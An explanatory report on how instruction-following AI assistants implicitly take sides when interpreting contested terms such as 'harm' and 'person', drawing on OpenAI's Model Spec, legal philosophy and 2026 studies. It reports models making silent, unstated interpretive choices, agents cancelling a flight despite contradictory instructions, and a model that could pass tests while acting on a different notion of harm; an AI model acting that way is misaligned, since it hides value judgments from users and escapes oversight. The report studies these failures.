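# How an AI that only follows instructions still takes sides on contested concepts

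## What is an instruction-following assistant, and what does it have to interpret?

An instruction-following assistant is an AI system that aims to do what its user or operator asks, within limits its developer sets, and has no goals of its own. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, comes close to this description when it drafts a letter or repairs a spreadsheet. The person or organisation whose instructions the assistant follows is its principal. A principal can be someone typing at home or a company that has built the assistant into its product, and one conversation often has both.

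An assistant that only follows instructions leaves the choice of goals to the people who give them. This makes it sound neutral, but it still has to work out what their words cover before it can act. If someone asks it to count the people a flood would affect, it has to decide whether to include tourists, and whether a woman who is eight months pregnant counts once or twice. A planner can usually settle the question about tourists by asking what the count is for. The pregnancy is harder because people who agree on every fact of the case still disagree about it, yet the assistant will return a number either way.

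### Doing what people ask, and doing what is good

Researchers call the main alternative value alignment. A value-aligned AI would act on its own values, which would be good if its training had gone well, and would do the right thing even if nobody had asked for it. The two approaches lead to different behavior when a person asks for something lawful that conflicts with the AI's values. Under OpenAI's rules, for example, a model should write a business plan for a tobacco company if a user asks for one, without dwelling on the need to justify selling tobacco.

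The example comes from OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a companion to the Model Spec, the company's public account of how its models should behave. (Such a document is generally called a model specification. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its own a constitution.) OpenAI writes that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. It argues that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would become a judge of morality for everyone who uses them.

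Several alignment researchers expect other developers to aim for instruction-following too, at least in the first systems that match human abilities in every area. One reason is that customers want help with their own projects, and would probably not keep paying for an assistant that spent its computing time on whatever was best for humanity. Developers also train for instruction-following already, since a model that often ignored requests would be hard to sell. An assistant that follows instructions ought to stop when told to, so a developer who has made a mistake can correct it. The developer also does not need to write down what human values are first. Some researchers doubt anyone could do that even in principle, because people's values conflict and change with experience.

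The people who make this forecast worry about it, because a system whose only goal is to carry out its latest instruction has a reason to prevent the next one, and because people give foolish and malicious instructions. Real training also teaches systems to refuse harmful requests and gives them practice at hard problems, so nobody has built an assistant that only follows instructions. Search engines are comparable. They filter out piracy and pornography in line with a community's values, whatever the individual searcher would like, but the searcher still chooses the query.

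The distinction between the two aims has also become less sharp. OpenAI published a new version of the Spec on 29 October 2026. The company wrote in its post on the revision, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment where their instructions don't address the situation. The new text puts faithfulness to human intent first among five values. CNA reported in *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (2026) that this requires models to understand what users, developers and OpenAI intend and value, rather than simply follow instructions literally.

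OpenAI also limits how far a model should go in inferring what a user wants, in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. A model that takes every instruction literally fails in cases its users did not foresee, while one that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgment for theirs. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat that prediction as a decision the user has already made. Such an assistant has more to interpret than a literal one, because it has to consider what the person meant as well as what the words cover.

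### Whose instruction counts

A single conversation can carry instructions from several parties, and they can conflict. OpenAI deals with this by a ranking that it calls the chain of command. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has five levels, from the strongest to the weakest:

1. Root: rules that appear only in the Spec and its detailed policies, and that no message can override.
2. System: rules that OpenAI sets and can vary, for instance by product or by the user's age.
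3. Developer: instructions from the businesses and programmers who build on the model. Anthropic calls them operators.
4. User: instructions from the person in the conversation.
5. Guideline: defaults that give way to context without anyone having to say so. A user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has lifted the guideline against swearing.

Commands in web pages, quoted documents and the output of software tools have no authority by default. To answer a request, the model should gather every instruction that might apply, then drop those that conflict with a higher-ranking one, those that a later message at the same level has replaced, and those that look like mistakes. For example, a hard safety rule overrides a user's request for help with a bomb, but the model will generally mock a user without mercy if asked, because the request outranks the default against abuse. If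 two root rules conflict, the model should default to doing nothing.

The present order dates from September 2025, when OpenAI moved the root level above the system level, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Mowshowitz reviewed the changes of October 2026 and found the ranking fundamentally the same, though OpenAI had moved the section on controlling side effects from root to user level. The order describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and the company concedes that its current models do not yet fully do so.

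Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and thinks the October revision, if anything, widened the contrast. By that description, Claude is further from a pure instruction-follower than OpenAI's models are. But operators and users still send it requests in ordinary words, so it has to interpret the same words.

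Ranking instructions determines which ones take priority, but the assistant still has to interpret them, and some of the hardest words to interpret are in the highest-ranked rules. The root rules in OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec mostly forbid conduct that could contribute to catastrophic risks, cause direct physical harm to people, break laws or undermine the chain of command. Applying them requires an interpretation of both "harm" and "people". The 2026 revision makes minimising harm one of its five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports the company's explanation of this value as respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Readers must still decide which consequences count as harms.

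The user cannot supply the missing meaning at this level either. In the 2025 text, OpenAI forbids the model to let lower-ranked content influence its interpretation of higher-ranked principles. This is presumably meant to stop people from talking a model out of its limits. As a side effect, the model has to take its reading of "harm" in a root rule from OpenAI's text and its own training.

### Four gaps between words and action

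Words can fall short of settling an action in several ways, which call for different remedies.

| Gap | An everyday instruction | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "Clean up my desktop." | Whether to tidy the files or delete them |
| Vagueness | "Archive my old emails." | How old an email has to be |
| Missing detail | "Write code to sort this list." | Whether to explain the code or just deliver it |
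| Contested concept | "Take anything harmful off the children's reading list." | Whether a book that upsets a child has harmed the child |

The desktop and code examples come from OpenAI, and in its version of the desktop example the assistant deletes everything. An ambiguous instruction has two or more separate meanings, but the speaker normally had one of them in mind, so asking them will clear it up. A vague word has a single meaning without a sharp boundary. For example, an email doesn't become old on any particular day, so the assistant can set the cutoff at six months or a year without being wrong, as long as it says which.

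Sometimes every word of an instruction is clear, but the principal has left out a detail. Context can often supply it. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes a case from the new Spec in which a user wants help comparing job offers. The model may use priorities that the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes those assumptions visible and lets the user correct them. In another of the new examples, which Mowshowitz reproduces, a user asks the model to order pad thai, and an old order confirmation among the available emails mentions a severe peanut allergy. The model should ask whether to add a note about the allergy, rather than place the order without mentioning it or add the note silently.

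A concept is contested when informed people disagree about how to apply it correctly even though they agree on all the facts. Two librarians can agree about what is in a book and how children react to it, and still disagree about whether it harms children, so studying the children more closely may not settle the question. Asking the principal helps only in part, because the principal may never have thought about the question, and the parents and children, who have a stake in the answer, are not in the conversation. The principal can choose a meaning for the task, and the assistant can then proceed, but that meaning is still one side's position in the dispute.

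A word like "harm" can be contested and also vague, because nobody can say exactly how bad a bruise must be before it counts. One way to tell vagueness from contestation is to see how people respond to someone else's answer. A person who would have archived emails after six months won't think a colleague who chose twelve is wrong about what counts as old, whereas the librarians do think each other wrong.

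Disagreements over contested concepts often continue after each side has defined its terms. If the librarians disagree about "harm" only because each uses the word in a different sense, as must sometimes happen, defining it would end the quarrel. But people in such quarrels often go on to argue about whose definition should govern the reading list, so ambiguity can't fully explain why these concepts are contested.

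It is reasonable to hope that better models will resolve ambiguity and fill in missing detail, since a more capable model can infer more from context about what a person meant. OpenAI does not extend that hope to disputes about values. In its account of the Spec, it writes that models often work where there is no one morally correct answer that everyone can agree on, and that "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" in ethics. It adds that ambiguity does more harm as models become more capable and more widely used. The rest of this report deals with contested concepts.

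### Commitments without beliefs

Suppose that a county plans a reservoir and asks an assistant for a script that counts the people affected. The script counts the names on the register of residents and prints 4,112. The register lists only people who have already been born, so the total leaves out every current pregnancy and every child yet to be born who will grow up beside the water over the next fifty years. Whether any of them belong among the "people affected" is disputed, but the script applies one answer by excluding them all. If the county uses the total to set its compensation budget, that answer will affect how much it spends.

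An implicit commitment is an answer to a disputed question that a system's behaviour presupposes, whether or not the system states or believes it. The behaviour presupposes an answer if the output would no longer be a correct way to carry out the instruction if a rival answer were right. If 4,112 is the correct total only on the view that the unborn do not count, then the script has that commitment. This test depends only on behaviour, so the same output from the same instruction gets the same result whether it came from a language model, a forty-line script or an inattentive clerk. The definition therefore doesn't depend on whether language models have beliefs.

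The test needs care because a single output rarely identifies a single commitment. If everyone in the county office uses "people affected" to mean current residents, the count is correct on any view of the unborn and takes no side about them. The evidence is stronger if an assistant makes the same omission in a risk assessment, a housing forecast and a hospital plan, for principals with different purposes, because local shorthand is then no longer a good explanation. An output can also avoid a particular commitment. A script that printed two totals, one with expected births and one without, would leave that choice to the county, though somebody would still have to decide how many years of births to include.

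Commitments in this sense are common and mostly harmless. A paper form that offers only the boxes "married" and "single" carries a commitment about how to classify unmarried couples who live together, even though a form has no views. An implicit commitment in an assistant's work is open to criticism only if it was a bad one for the task or if nobody involved knew they were relying on it.

An interpretive default is the reading an assistant gives a term when nobody has told it which one to use. OpenAI uses the word "default" for something close to this, the assistant's "best guess" at how to behave when the user or developer has not specified a preference. OpenAI's defaults are listed in a document, and many of them concern things like tone and objectivity, but an interpretive default need not be written down anywhere. Training can lead a model to read "people" as "people now alive" without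 anyone having decided that it should, although a written specification can also shape how it reads such terms.

The default is the assistant's habit, while the commitment belongs to a particular piece of work. If the county adds "include expected births", the assistant sets its default aside, and the new total reflects a commitment the county chose. If the county adds nothing, the commitment comes from the default. The assistant could not have avoided the choice by following the request more literally, because the wording left open whether to count expected births.

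## Why can an instruction not settle its own meaning?

The county could have changed its total by adding three words to its request. This makes it look as if implicit commitments come from careless wording, and as if a principal who defined every term would leave the assistant nothing to decide. Lawyers and philosophers have argued about that idea since the nineteenth century, with servants, pupils and judges in the assistant's place, and many of them think it is wrong. Their reasons fit together into an argument with four premises:

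1. To act on an instruction, an assistant has to treat each case it meets as covered by the words or not covered.
2. The words leave some cases open, however many definitions the principal adds.
3. If a word stands for a contested concept, common sense and the principal's intentions leave some of those cases open too.
4. An assistant that finishes the task has treated the open cases one way rather than another.

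If all four are true, finishing such a task means taking a side. The argument allows that most instructions are perfectly clear.

The first premise applies only to tasks that depend on what a contested concept means. An assistant doesn't have to know what counts as harm to correct the spelling in a safety policy, but it does if someone asks it to flag every incident report that describes harm.

### Adding more words

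Francis Lieber, a nineteenth-century German-American jurist, imagined a housekeeper who hands a servant some money and tells him to fetch some soupmeat. Lieber counted eight things the servant has to work out for himself. For example, the money is for the meat and not a present, he should go to the family's usual butcher, and the meat is for the household and not for him. The housekeeper could not have removed all doubt by saying these things aloud, because each would need explaining in turn. If told to buy the best meat he could get at a fair price, the servant would still have to judge what price is fair. Lieber concluded that every speaker has to rely at some point on the listener's common sense and good faith.

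English lawyers of his time had tried to do without them. When a boiler exploded on a Thames steamer in June 1838 and killed a fireman, the coroner's jury described the accident in one very long sentence, with "then and there" at almost every step. The court still found two gaps that made it invalid. The jury had given the date the man was aboard but not, strictly speaking, the date of the explosion, and "instantly died" did not establish when he died.

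Even if the jury had carried on, that would not have been enough, for reasons Wittgenstein (1953) gave in *Philosophical Investigations*. A signpost points along a road, but nothing on it shows that a traveller should go the way the finger points rather than the opposite way. Someone could add a rule for reading signposts, but travellers would then need to know how to read that rule. In another example, a teacher trains a pupil to keep adding two and tests him on numbers up to 1000. Beyond 1000 the pupil writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and believes he has gone on in the same way. The teacher can't refute him by repeating the examples, because they fit "add two up to 1000 and four after that" just as well.

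Wittgenstein thought a signpost was in order if it did its job in normal circumstances, and that an explanation only had to prevent the misunderstandings that would otherwise occur, not every imaginable one. People learn a rule by training, go on to apply it in much the same way as each other, and hardly ever quarrel about whether someone has added two. He therefore did not conclude that anything counts as following a rule, and his regress is no reason to think that ordinary instructions fail. It does mean that people need training and custom, as well as the words, to follow an instruction correctly.

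He also objected to calling every application of a rule an interpretation, because people mostly apply rules without considering alternatives. This is consistent with the first premise, because an implicit commitment depends only on behaviour.

### Cases nobody foresaw

Custom is a good guide to familiar cases, but it can leave unfamiliar ones undecided. Friedrich Waismann, a philosopher who had access to drafts of Wittgenstein's book, called this "open texture" and found it in most words for things we can observe. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a word as open-textured if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts determine whether the word applies. Waismann asked what we should call a cat that grew to a gigantic size or came back from the dead, or a metal that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new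 kind of radiation. Nobody has ever had to decide whether the first would be a cat or the second would be gold.

Waismann distinguishes open texture from vagueness. People know how to sharpen a vague word, as they do when they choose a cutoff for "old" emails, but with open texture they don't know in advance where they will need a sharper rule. The word "mother" used to cause little trouble, because the woman who supplied the egg was always the woman who carried the child. Reproductive medicine can now split those roles between two women, and the older use of the word doesn't determine which one is the mother.

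Some philosophers would make an exception for gold. Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke popularized the view that "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of ordinary samples. On this view, scientists can discover whether the strange metal is gold. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on this, but they point out that people also classify things for reasons that have little to do with science, as when a cook groups tomatoes with lettuce and a botanist groups them with oranges. The exception would not help much with a word like "consent", because it is hard to imagine a laboratory result that showed what consent is.

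*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for failing to separate gaps in meaning from gaps in knowledge. The difference matters for AI because an assistant can close gaps in knowledge by learning more, without its principal's help. A gap in meaning usually closes when people agree on how to treat the new case, let the word have two senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". But an assistant may have to act on the case before any of this has happened.

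Judges often have to apply rules whose wording doesn't settle the case. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart called the clear cases the core of a word's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra. Whoever applies the rule in the penumbra has to make a decision that is "not dictated to him". He can't deduce the answer, because logic only shows what follows once he has decided whether a toy car is a vehicle.

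Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied to Hart by asking whether a rule against vehicles in the park would stop patriots from mounting a military truck on a pedestal there as a war memorial. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, explains that Fuller took Hart to mean that the ordinary sense of "vehicle" fixes the rule's core. A truck is a vehicle in that sense, yet it seems doubtful that the rule bans the memorial. Fuller concluded that the language of a rule can never determine an outcome by itself.

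That conclusion is much stronger than the second premise, which only requires that some cases be open, as Hart already believed. The truck also doesn't obviously show a gap in the meaning of "vehicle". One could say that the truck is a vehicle and the rule should have an exception for memorials. The distinction makes little difference to a guard at the gate, because he can know exactly what "vehicle" means and still not know whether to let the truck in.

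Courts reduce doubts about a rule's wording over time. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024), which applies Hart's theory to AI, describes how decisions about a disputed phrase accumulate until people can predict how judges will read it. A park-keeper who knows that the court has banned mopeds and allowed wheelchairs can make a good guess about mobility scooters. Courts make such guesses easier by publishing their decisions and the reasons for them. An assistant that interprets "harm" in a private conversation leaves no such record for the next user to consult or challenge.

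### Where common sense runs out

In the examples so far, common sense fills the gaps that words leave, and Lieber's servant comes home with the right meat. John Searle, an American philosopher, pointed out that "cut" has the same literal meaning in "cut the grass" and "cut the cake". But someone who stabs the lawn with a knife, or runs a mower over the cake, has not done what they were asked. A dictionary doesn't need to explain this, because people know what lawns and cakes are for.

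A speaker can mean to exclude something without having thought of it. In an example of Wittgenstein's, someone says "Shew the children a game", the listener teaches them to gamble with dice, and the speaker protests that he didn't mean that sort of game. He can be telling the truth even if gambling never crossed his mind. An assistant that has learned enough about children, parents and gambling should also be able to tell that the request excludes gambling.

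Common sense can settle what an instruction means only as far as people share it. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described some concepts, including art and democracy, as "essentially contested". These concepts express approval, and they have several parts that people can rank differently. Two people may agree that elections, equality and participation all belong to democracy, yet disagree about whether a country with fair elections and extreme inequality is very democratic. Arguing may not resolve their disagreement. People can disagree about harm and consent in the same way, although "harm" expresses disapproval.

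A hospital can easily define harm as any injury that needs treatment, and a machine can apply that definition, but it is still one side's position on what harm is. Wittgenstein compared the search for definitions in ethics to drawing a sharp outline around a blurred picture. If the colours merge completely, one outline fits as well as another. *Metis AI* (2026) argues that AI needs operational definitions, meaning definitions that a machine can apply, and that essentially contested concepts resist them by nature. The second claim is not quite right, since the hospital's definition of harm is operational.

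The third premise doesn't depend on Gallie being right that such disputes are essential to the concepts. People might one day agree about what a person is, but the assistant has to act now, while they disagree.

### Rules and principles for machines

In *How Should AI Interpret Rules?*, Licato (2021) imagines a homeowners' association that gives a guard robot Hart's rule, "No vehicles in the park." The next day the robot throws out a child's toy car. The association limits the rule to motorized vehicles and tells the robot to respond to violations appropriately. The robot then does nothing about a deafening motorcycle, because it can't work out what response is appropriate. After further corrections, it turns away a quiet electric motorcycle, although residents had only complained about noise, and tries to stop an ambulance. It also bans half of a group of mini-mopeds and ignores the rest,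 because its confidence that each was a vehicle was just above 50% for the ones it banned and just below for the others. Finally, the association replaces "vehicle" with a limit of 75 decibels and adds that the robot may allow reasonable exceptions.

Licato argues that nobody can give an artificial agent zero discretion, even by telling it to do nothing when it is unsure, because doing nothing is also a decision and an agent that is bad at interpretation may not notice that it ought to be unsure. This supports the fourth premise. For example, an assistant that leaves a doubtful record in a database has kept it. The assistant can avoid taking a side by asking its principal which reading to use, but the task must then wait for an answer.

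Licato proposes that a machine should adopt the reading whose supporting arguments are hardest to rebut. Suppose a charity wants to hold its annual picnic in the park, and its scooters produce 75.1 decibels. The robot would list arguments from the rule's ordinary meaning, its purpose, past decisions and its writers' intentions, then try to rebut each one, as opposing lawyers do in court. In 2021 AI could not reliably produce such a list, but today's assistants do so easily. The more lasting difficulty is that two readings may withstand rebuttal equally well if they rest on different rankings of values, as Licato concedes. He would then choose the reading more acceptable to the group the machine mainly answers to, which could be its owners, the public or an ethics committee. This would at least make the choice explicit, but someone must still decide which group the machine mainly answers to.

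Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that the principles developers write for their models have similar gaps. Even a clearly worded principle can leave open how broadly to read it, which features of a case matter, and how much weight it has against other principles. A model that receives an unclear request might ask a question, give a tentative answer, refuse, or offer something more limited. Razeghi regards these as different ways of applying the principles, not just differences in style.

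Models learn what people prefer from comparisons between answers, and Razeghi's evidence comes from a study of these comparisons by Maarten Buyl and colleagues. In a large share of them, the principles either conflicted or didn't clearly favour any answer, so the person or model labelling them had to decide. These findings support the second premise better than the third, because principles such as honesty and kindness can conflict even if everyone agrees on what they are.

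Buyl and colleagues also found that annotators disagreed in some cases where the principles all pointed the same way. Razeghi would say these annotators misread or ignored the principles. Some of them probably did, but two careful annotators with different ideas of harm would produce the same pattern in the data.

Razeghi then shows why common tests may not reveal how a model applies its principles. Many tests use prepared answers, while in real use the model writes its own. Let P be the distribution of requests together with the model's own answers, and let Q be the distribution of the same requests with the prepared answers. Suppose that a loss function scores each answer from 0, for no violation, up to a maximum of L. The average losses under P and Q can then differ by at most

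2L × TV(P, Q)

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one event. (Since the loss is never negative here, L × TV would be enough.) For example, if a model answers 30% of requests with a clarifying question and none of the prepared answers is a question, TV is at least 0.3. If the loss function treated those questions as complete failures and everything else as fine, the model's true average loss would be 0.3L, and the test would report zero. In the same way, a model could give sensible ratings to prepared answers about harm and still act on a different idea of harm when it does the work itself.

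*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that current alignment methods have no mechanism for handling ambiguity when people write rules or when models apply them. It adapts two from American law: prompts based on the canons that courts use to interpret statutes, and a procedure that rewrites rules to make them less ambiguous. Both showed some promise in early experiments. They would help with the mini-mopeds, since a rule should apply to everyone in the same way. They would help less with contested concepts, because a model that interprets "harm" consistently still takes one side in the dispute over what it means.

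### One instruction with 36 readings

Here is an invented example. A clinic asks an assistant to tidy the register of a research study: "Remove every person who has not consented, harm no one, and keep a faithful copy of the rest." Suppose that the main terms have these readings:

- A person is a living human being who has been born; or any human being who has been born, living or dead; or any human being at all, including the unborn.
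- Someone has consented if they knew about the study and did not object; or if they signed the form; or if they signed it after someone explained the study to them.
- Harming someone means causing them actual damage; or it also includes exposing them to a serious risk.
- A faithful copy reproduces each record exactly; or it corrects obvious errors.

There are 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 ways to combine them. In the table, Reading A uses the first option on each line and Reading B uses the last.

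| Record in the register | Reading A | Reading B |
|---|---|---|
| A woman who signed after a nurse explained the study. Her birth year, 1991, appears as 2091. | Kept, with 2091 | Kept, with 1991 |
| A man who signed without any explanation | Kept | Removed |
| A woman who read a letter about the study and never replied | Kept | Removed |
| A man who died before the clinic told anyone about the study | Kept | Removed |
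| An unborn child with a separate record | Kept | Removed |
| A woman who refused. Her doctors can find her severe allergy only in this register. | Removed | Kept |

No record is identical in the two registers. Reading B uses the strictest definition of consent, yet its register still includes the one woman who refused. Each of the other 34 combinations produces yet another register, because each of the four terms affects different records.

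The clinic's lawyers would rule out some of these combinations, and a sensible clerk would rule out others. The count also omits at least one choice, which is which instruction takes priority. Under Reading B, the ban on harm overrides the order to remove people. An assistant that reversed that ranking would also delete the allergy record.

### Ordinary usage

A practical objection is that words mean what people ordinarily use them to mean, so an assistant should follow usage and not worry about philosophy. Ordinary usage does settle more cases than some of the lawyers' puzzles suggest. A dictionary definition of "vehicle" might cover a pushchair, but hardly anyone would call a pushchair a vehicle, so a park-keeper who follows usage when enforcing a ban on vehicles will let it in. Most requests to an assistant are no harder than this.

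Hart answered the objection by arguing that a judge who gives a word the meaning that would first occur to an ordinary person has adopted a social policy, and needs a reason for it. In criminal law there is a good reason, since people should be able to tell from the words of a statute what they could go to prison for. In other areas of law, the purpose of a statute may matter more. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* notes that bees are sometimes legally fish. A Californian court ruled this way in 2022 because the state's definition of fish includes invertebrates, and the ruling allowed officials to protect endangered bumblebees.

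Even a perfect record of usage would not settle what a contested concept means, because people on both sides of the dispute are competent speakers. Supporters and opponents of abortion rights, for example, both use the word "person" fluently. If an assistant followed the majority's usage, it would be taking the majority's side. Whether models follow ordinary usage at all is a separate question, which researchers have to test by experiment.

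### Whose commitment is it?

If the assistant does take a side, the commitment may belong to whoever it was acting for, as a letter belongs to the person who dictated it and not to the typist.

This is right about many cases, including some that the principal never considered. The teacher who said "add two" had not thought about what comes after 1000, but he can still say that he meant 1002. Wittgenstein explains that this means he would have said 1002 if someone had asked him at the time. The speaker who didn't want the children to gamble could say something similar. If a principal would have given a definite answer, an assistant that acts on that answer is carrying out the principal's commitment.

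The principal may not have a definite answer about a contested concept. A county official who has never thought about the unborn might include them if asked how many people will live beside the reservoir, and exclude them if asked how many people to compensate. Before anyone asks, it isn't clear that the official intends either to include or to exclude them. The assistant then has no instruction to follow on this point, so its own default determines the total.

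The official may still be responsible for the result, as employers often are for work they did not check. But being responsible for a choice is different from having made it. If the official doesn't know there was a choice, they have no reason to look for it in the script.

### Reading the principal perfectly

People who work on alignment have debated another objection, which would remove the problem. People want an assistant to do what they mean, and what they mean depends on their values. An assistant that understood those values perfectly, and had the right motivation, would behave as if they were its own. On this view, following instructions perfectly is the same as being aligned with the principal's values, so the assistant never has to add anything.

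The reply was that there are several ways to infer what someone values, and they conflict. Suppose someone keeps trying and failing to quit smoking. They may really want to quit, in which case each cigarette is a mistake, or they may really want to smoke and only try to stop because of what other people think. If they ask an assistant to order cigarettes, it can't act on both interpretations. Similarly, some people insist that they would hate a world without work, though others suspect they would enjoy it.

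The objector accepted that such conflicts exist, but suggested that perfect understanding would include knowing how the principal wanted to resolve them. That works if the principal has a view on this. Some smokers do, but others would be glad to have someone tell them which of their desires is the real one. And if the principal's view can itself be interpreted in more than one way, the assistant has the same problem again.

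Defenders of instruction-following argue more modestly that the principal can explain further, the assistant can ask, and small errors in its model of the principal's values do less damage than they would in a system that acted on those values directly. This is a good reason to prefer such an assistant, but it depends on someone noticing that an instruction needs clarifying. Even an assistant that completely shared its principal's values would be taking the principal's side on what counts as harm or consent.

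## Do assistants ask which meaning is intended, or decide silently?

An assistant could leave many of these choices to its principal by asking which meaning is intended when a term needs clarifying. In experiments published in 2026, models could often tell when clarification was needed but seldom asked for it.

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection based on real searches. Of these, 575 were ambiguous, like "Who played Annie?", since different actresses played her in 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked the question itself, the models nearly always answered it. Even the Claude models, which sought clarification most often, did so on at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages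 made the models ask even less often.

Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, which makes their recognition of ambiguous questions a little less impressive. The models were also old ones, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Newer models have a similar gap. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, on turning requests into database queries. Each request had three versions, two that specified different calculations and one that left the choice open. One open request was for the average daily rental price of films. If one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six, averaging the daily prices gives $2.00, but dividing the average price by the average rental period gives $1.50. All four models averaged the daily prices. Two mentioned that there was a choice,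 and only Sonnet 5.5 also gave the alternative.

Xu and colleagues ran 204 such tests, prompting the models to state any important assumption and to supply other interpretations. Even so, the best performer, Sonnet 5.5, returned both calculations for the open request in only 58% of the cases where it could do both when asked for each. The worst, GPT-6 Luna, did so in 15%.

Agents, which take actions as well as answering, have trouble holding back too. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair was sound, and the other had a flaw, such as an ambiguous action or a missing detail, that meant the agent should refuse or ask. On average, the agents acted correctly on 80.6% of the sound tasks but held back correctly on only 59.1% of the flawed ones. They were no more careful when a mistake would change something in the world than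 when it would only spoil a report. Several agents cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

### Why silent choices go unnoticed

Xu and colleagues use "silent choice" to mean a choice that a model makes without telling the user. A query that crashes is safer, because the user can see that something went wrong. A silent choice produces a plausible number that is correct on one reading of the question, so a check for errors won't catch it. For example, BIRD, a standard test of database queries, has a question about how many patients with a normal level of a certain enzyme are male. The official answer is 1,924, which counts laboratory records rather than people, though a reader couldn't tell that from the number. Counting each patient once gives 45.

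Developers can miss these choices too, because the BIRD benchmark accepts only one answer to each question. On 79 questions with two reasonable readings, accepting an answer based on either one raised the models' measured accuracy from 25% to 57%.

With contested concepts, a silent choice can also hide a value judgment. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) gives the example of a manager who asks a model which job applicant is most qualified. "Qualified" could refer to productivity, leadership or getting on with the team. If the model picks one meaning and confidently names a candidate, the manager may take the answer for an objective assessment. The paper calls this "normative smuggling". Its argument is conceptual, with no experiment, but the manager is in much the same position as someone reading the number 1,924.

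An assistant can word its answer cautiously and still choose one meaning without telling the user. In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) described 24 ambiguous social situations to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash in March 2025. In one, a supervisor had been unusually cold in two meetings, though nothing explicit had happened. By the researchers' count, only 9 of the 72 answers preserved the uncertainty. Most of the others included "maybe" or "it seems" but built up a single explanation and gave advice that assumed it was true.

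The count is rough, because only one researcher did the coding and the paper's other figures don't fit the total. All 24 Gemini answers and 23 of the 24 from GPT-4o gave advice of this kind, and 22 of the 24 from Claude hedged in this way, so at most three answers did neither. On either figure, very few answers left the question open.

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, found that asking a model the same question again, or asking how sure it is, does little to expose errors caused by a missing definition. They studied documents that give words a special meaning, such as a contract in which "Trademarks" covers only the names on an attached list, and withheld the definitions. In questions about an invented vocabulary, GPT-6 Astra got 36.5% wrong when a familiar word had a new meaning, but only 12.7% when the word itself was invented. DeepSeek V4 Flash repeated the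 same wrong answer ten times out of ten for 41% of its errors. On the redefined words, its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating wrong answers from right ones. Checking with a second model may not help either, since DeepSeek made 78% of the errors GPT-6 Astra made, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were independent. "Harm" and "person" are very familiar words, so an assistant may not detect that it lacks the intended definition.

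### What more asking costs

One remedy is to tell the assistant to ask which meaning is intended. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, tried this with GPT-5.4 on three sets of ambiguous requests. A program played the user. It was given one intended meaning for each request, and revealed the relevant part when the model asked about it or got it wrong. The table compares GPT-5.4 with no special instructions to GPT-5.4 told to ask whenever it detected ambiguity.

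| Task | Wrong assumptions per conversation | Turns per conversation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions (AmbigQA) | 0.81 → 0.28 | 1.90 → 4.20 | 63.5% → 59.8% |
| Database queries (Ambrosia) | 0.89 → 0.34 | 1.84 → 3.33 | 66.2% → 61.7% |
| Charts (nvBench 2.0) | 1.16 → 0.73 | 1.83 → 2.30 | 69.5% → 70.1% |

The model made far fewer wrong assumptions, but conversations grew longer and accuracy fell on two of the three tasks. Many of its questions wasted time. On AmbigQA, it asked 1.83 questions per conversation about things it had already covered. Dutta and colleagues then wrote a more careful prompt, based on mistakes in 600 earlier conversations. It kept AmbigQA conversations to 2.10 turns and accuracy at 64.7%, but wrong assumptions fell only to 0.68.

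Training can teach a model to choose its questions better. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, developed a method called CIGAsk that adds two rewards to the usual one for a correct answer. One is for timing. The model gains 0.3 points if it asks about an ambiguous query and loses 0.3 if it doesn't. If the query is clear, it loses 0.3 for asking and gets nothing for not asking.

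The other reward measures how much the user's reply helped. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the reply, and the reward is proportional to

log P(correct answer, given the reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply)

Suppose a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, and the table lists one for 2018 and one for 2019. Asking "Which year?" might raise the probability of the correct answer from 0.5 to nearly 1, a difference of about 0.69 in natural log probability. An irrelevant question, such as whether the user likes tables, would make a difference of roughly zero.

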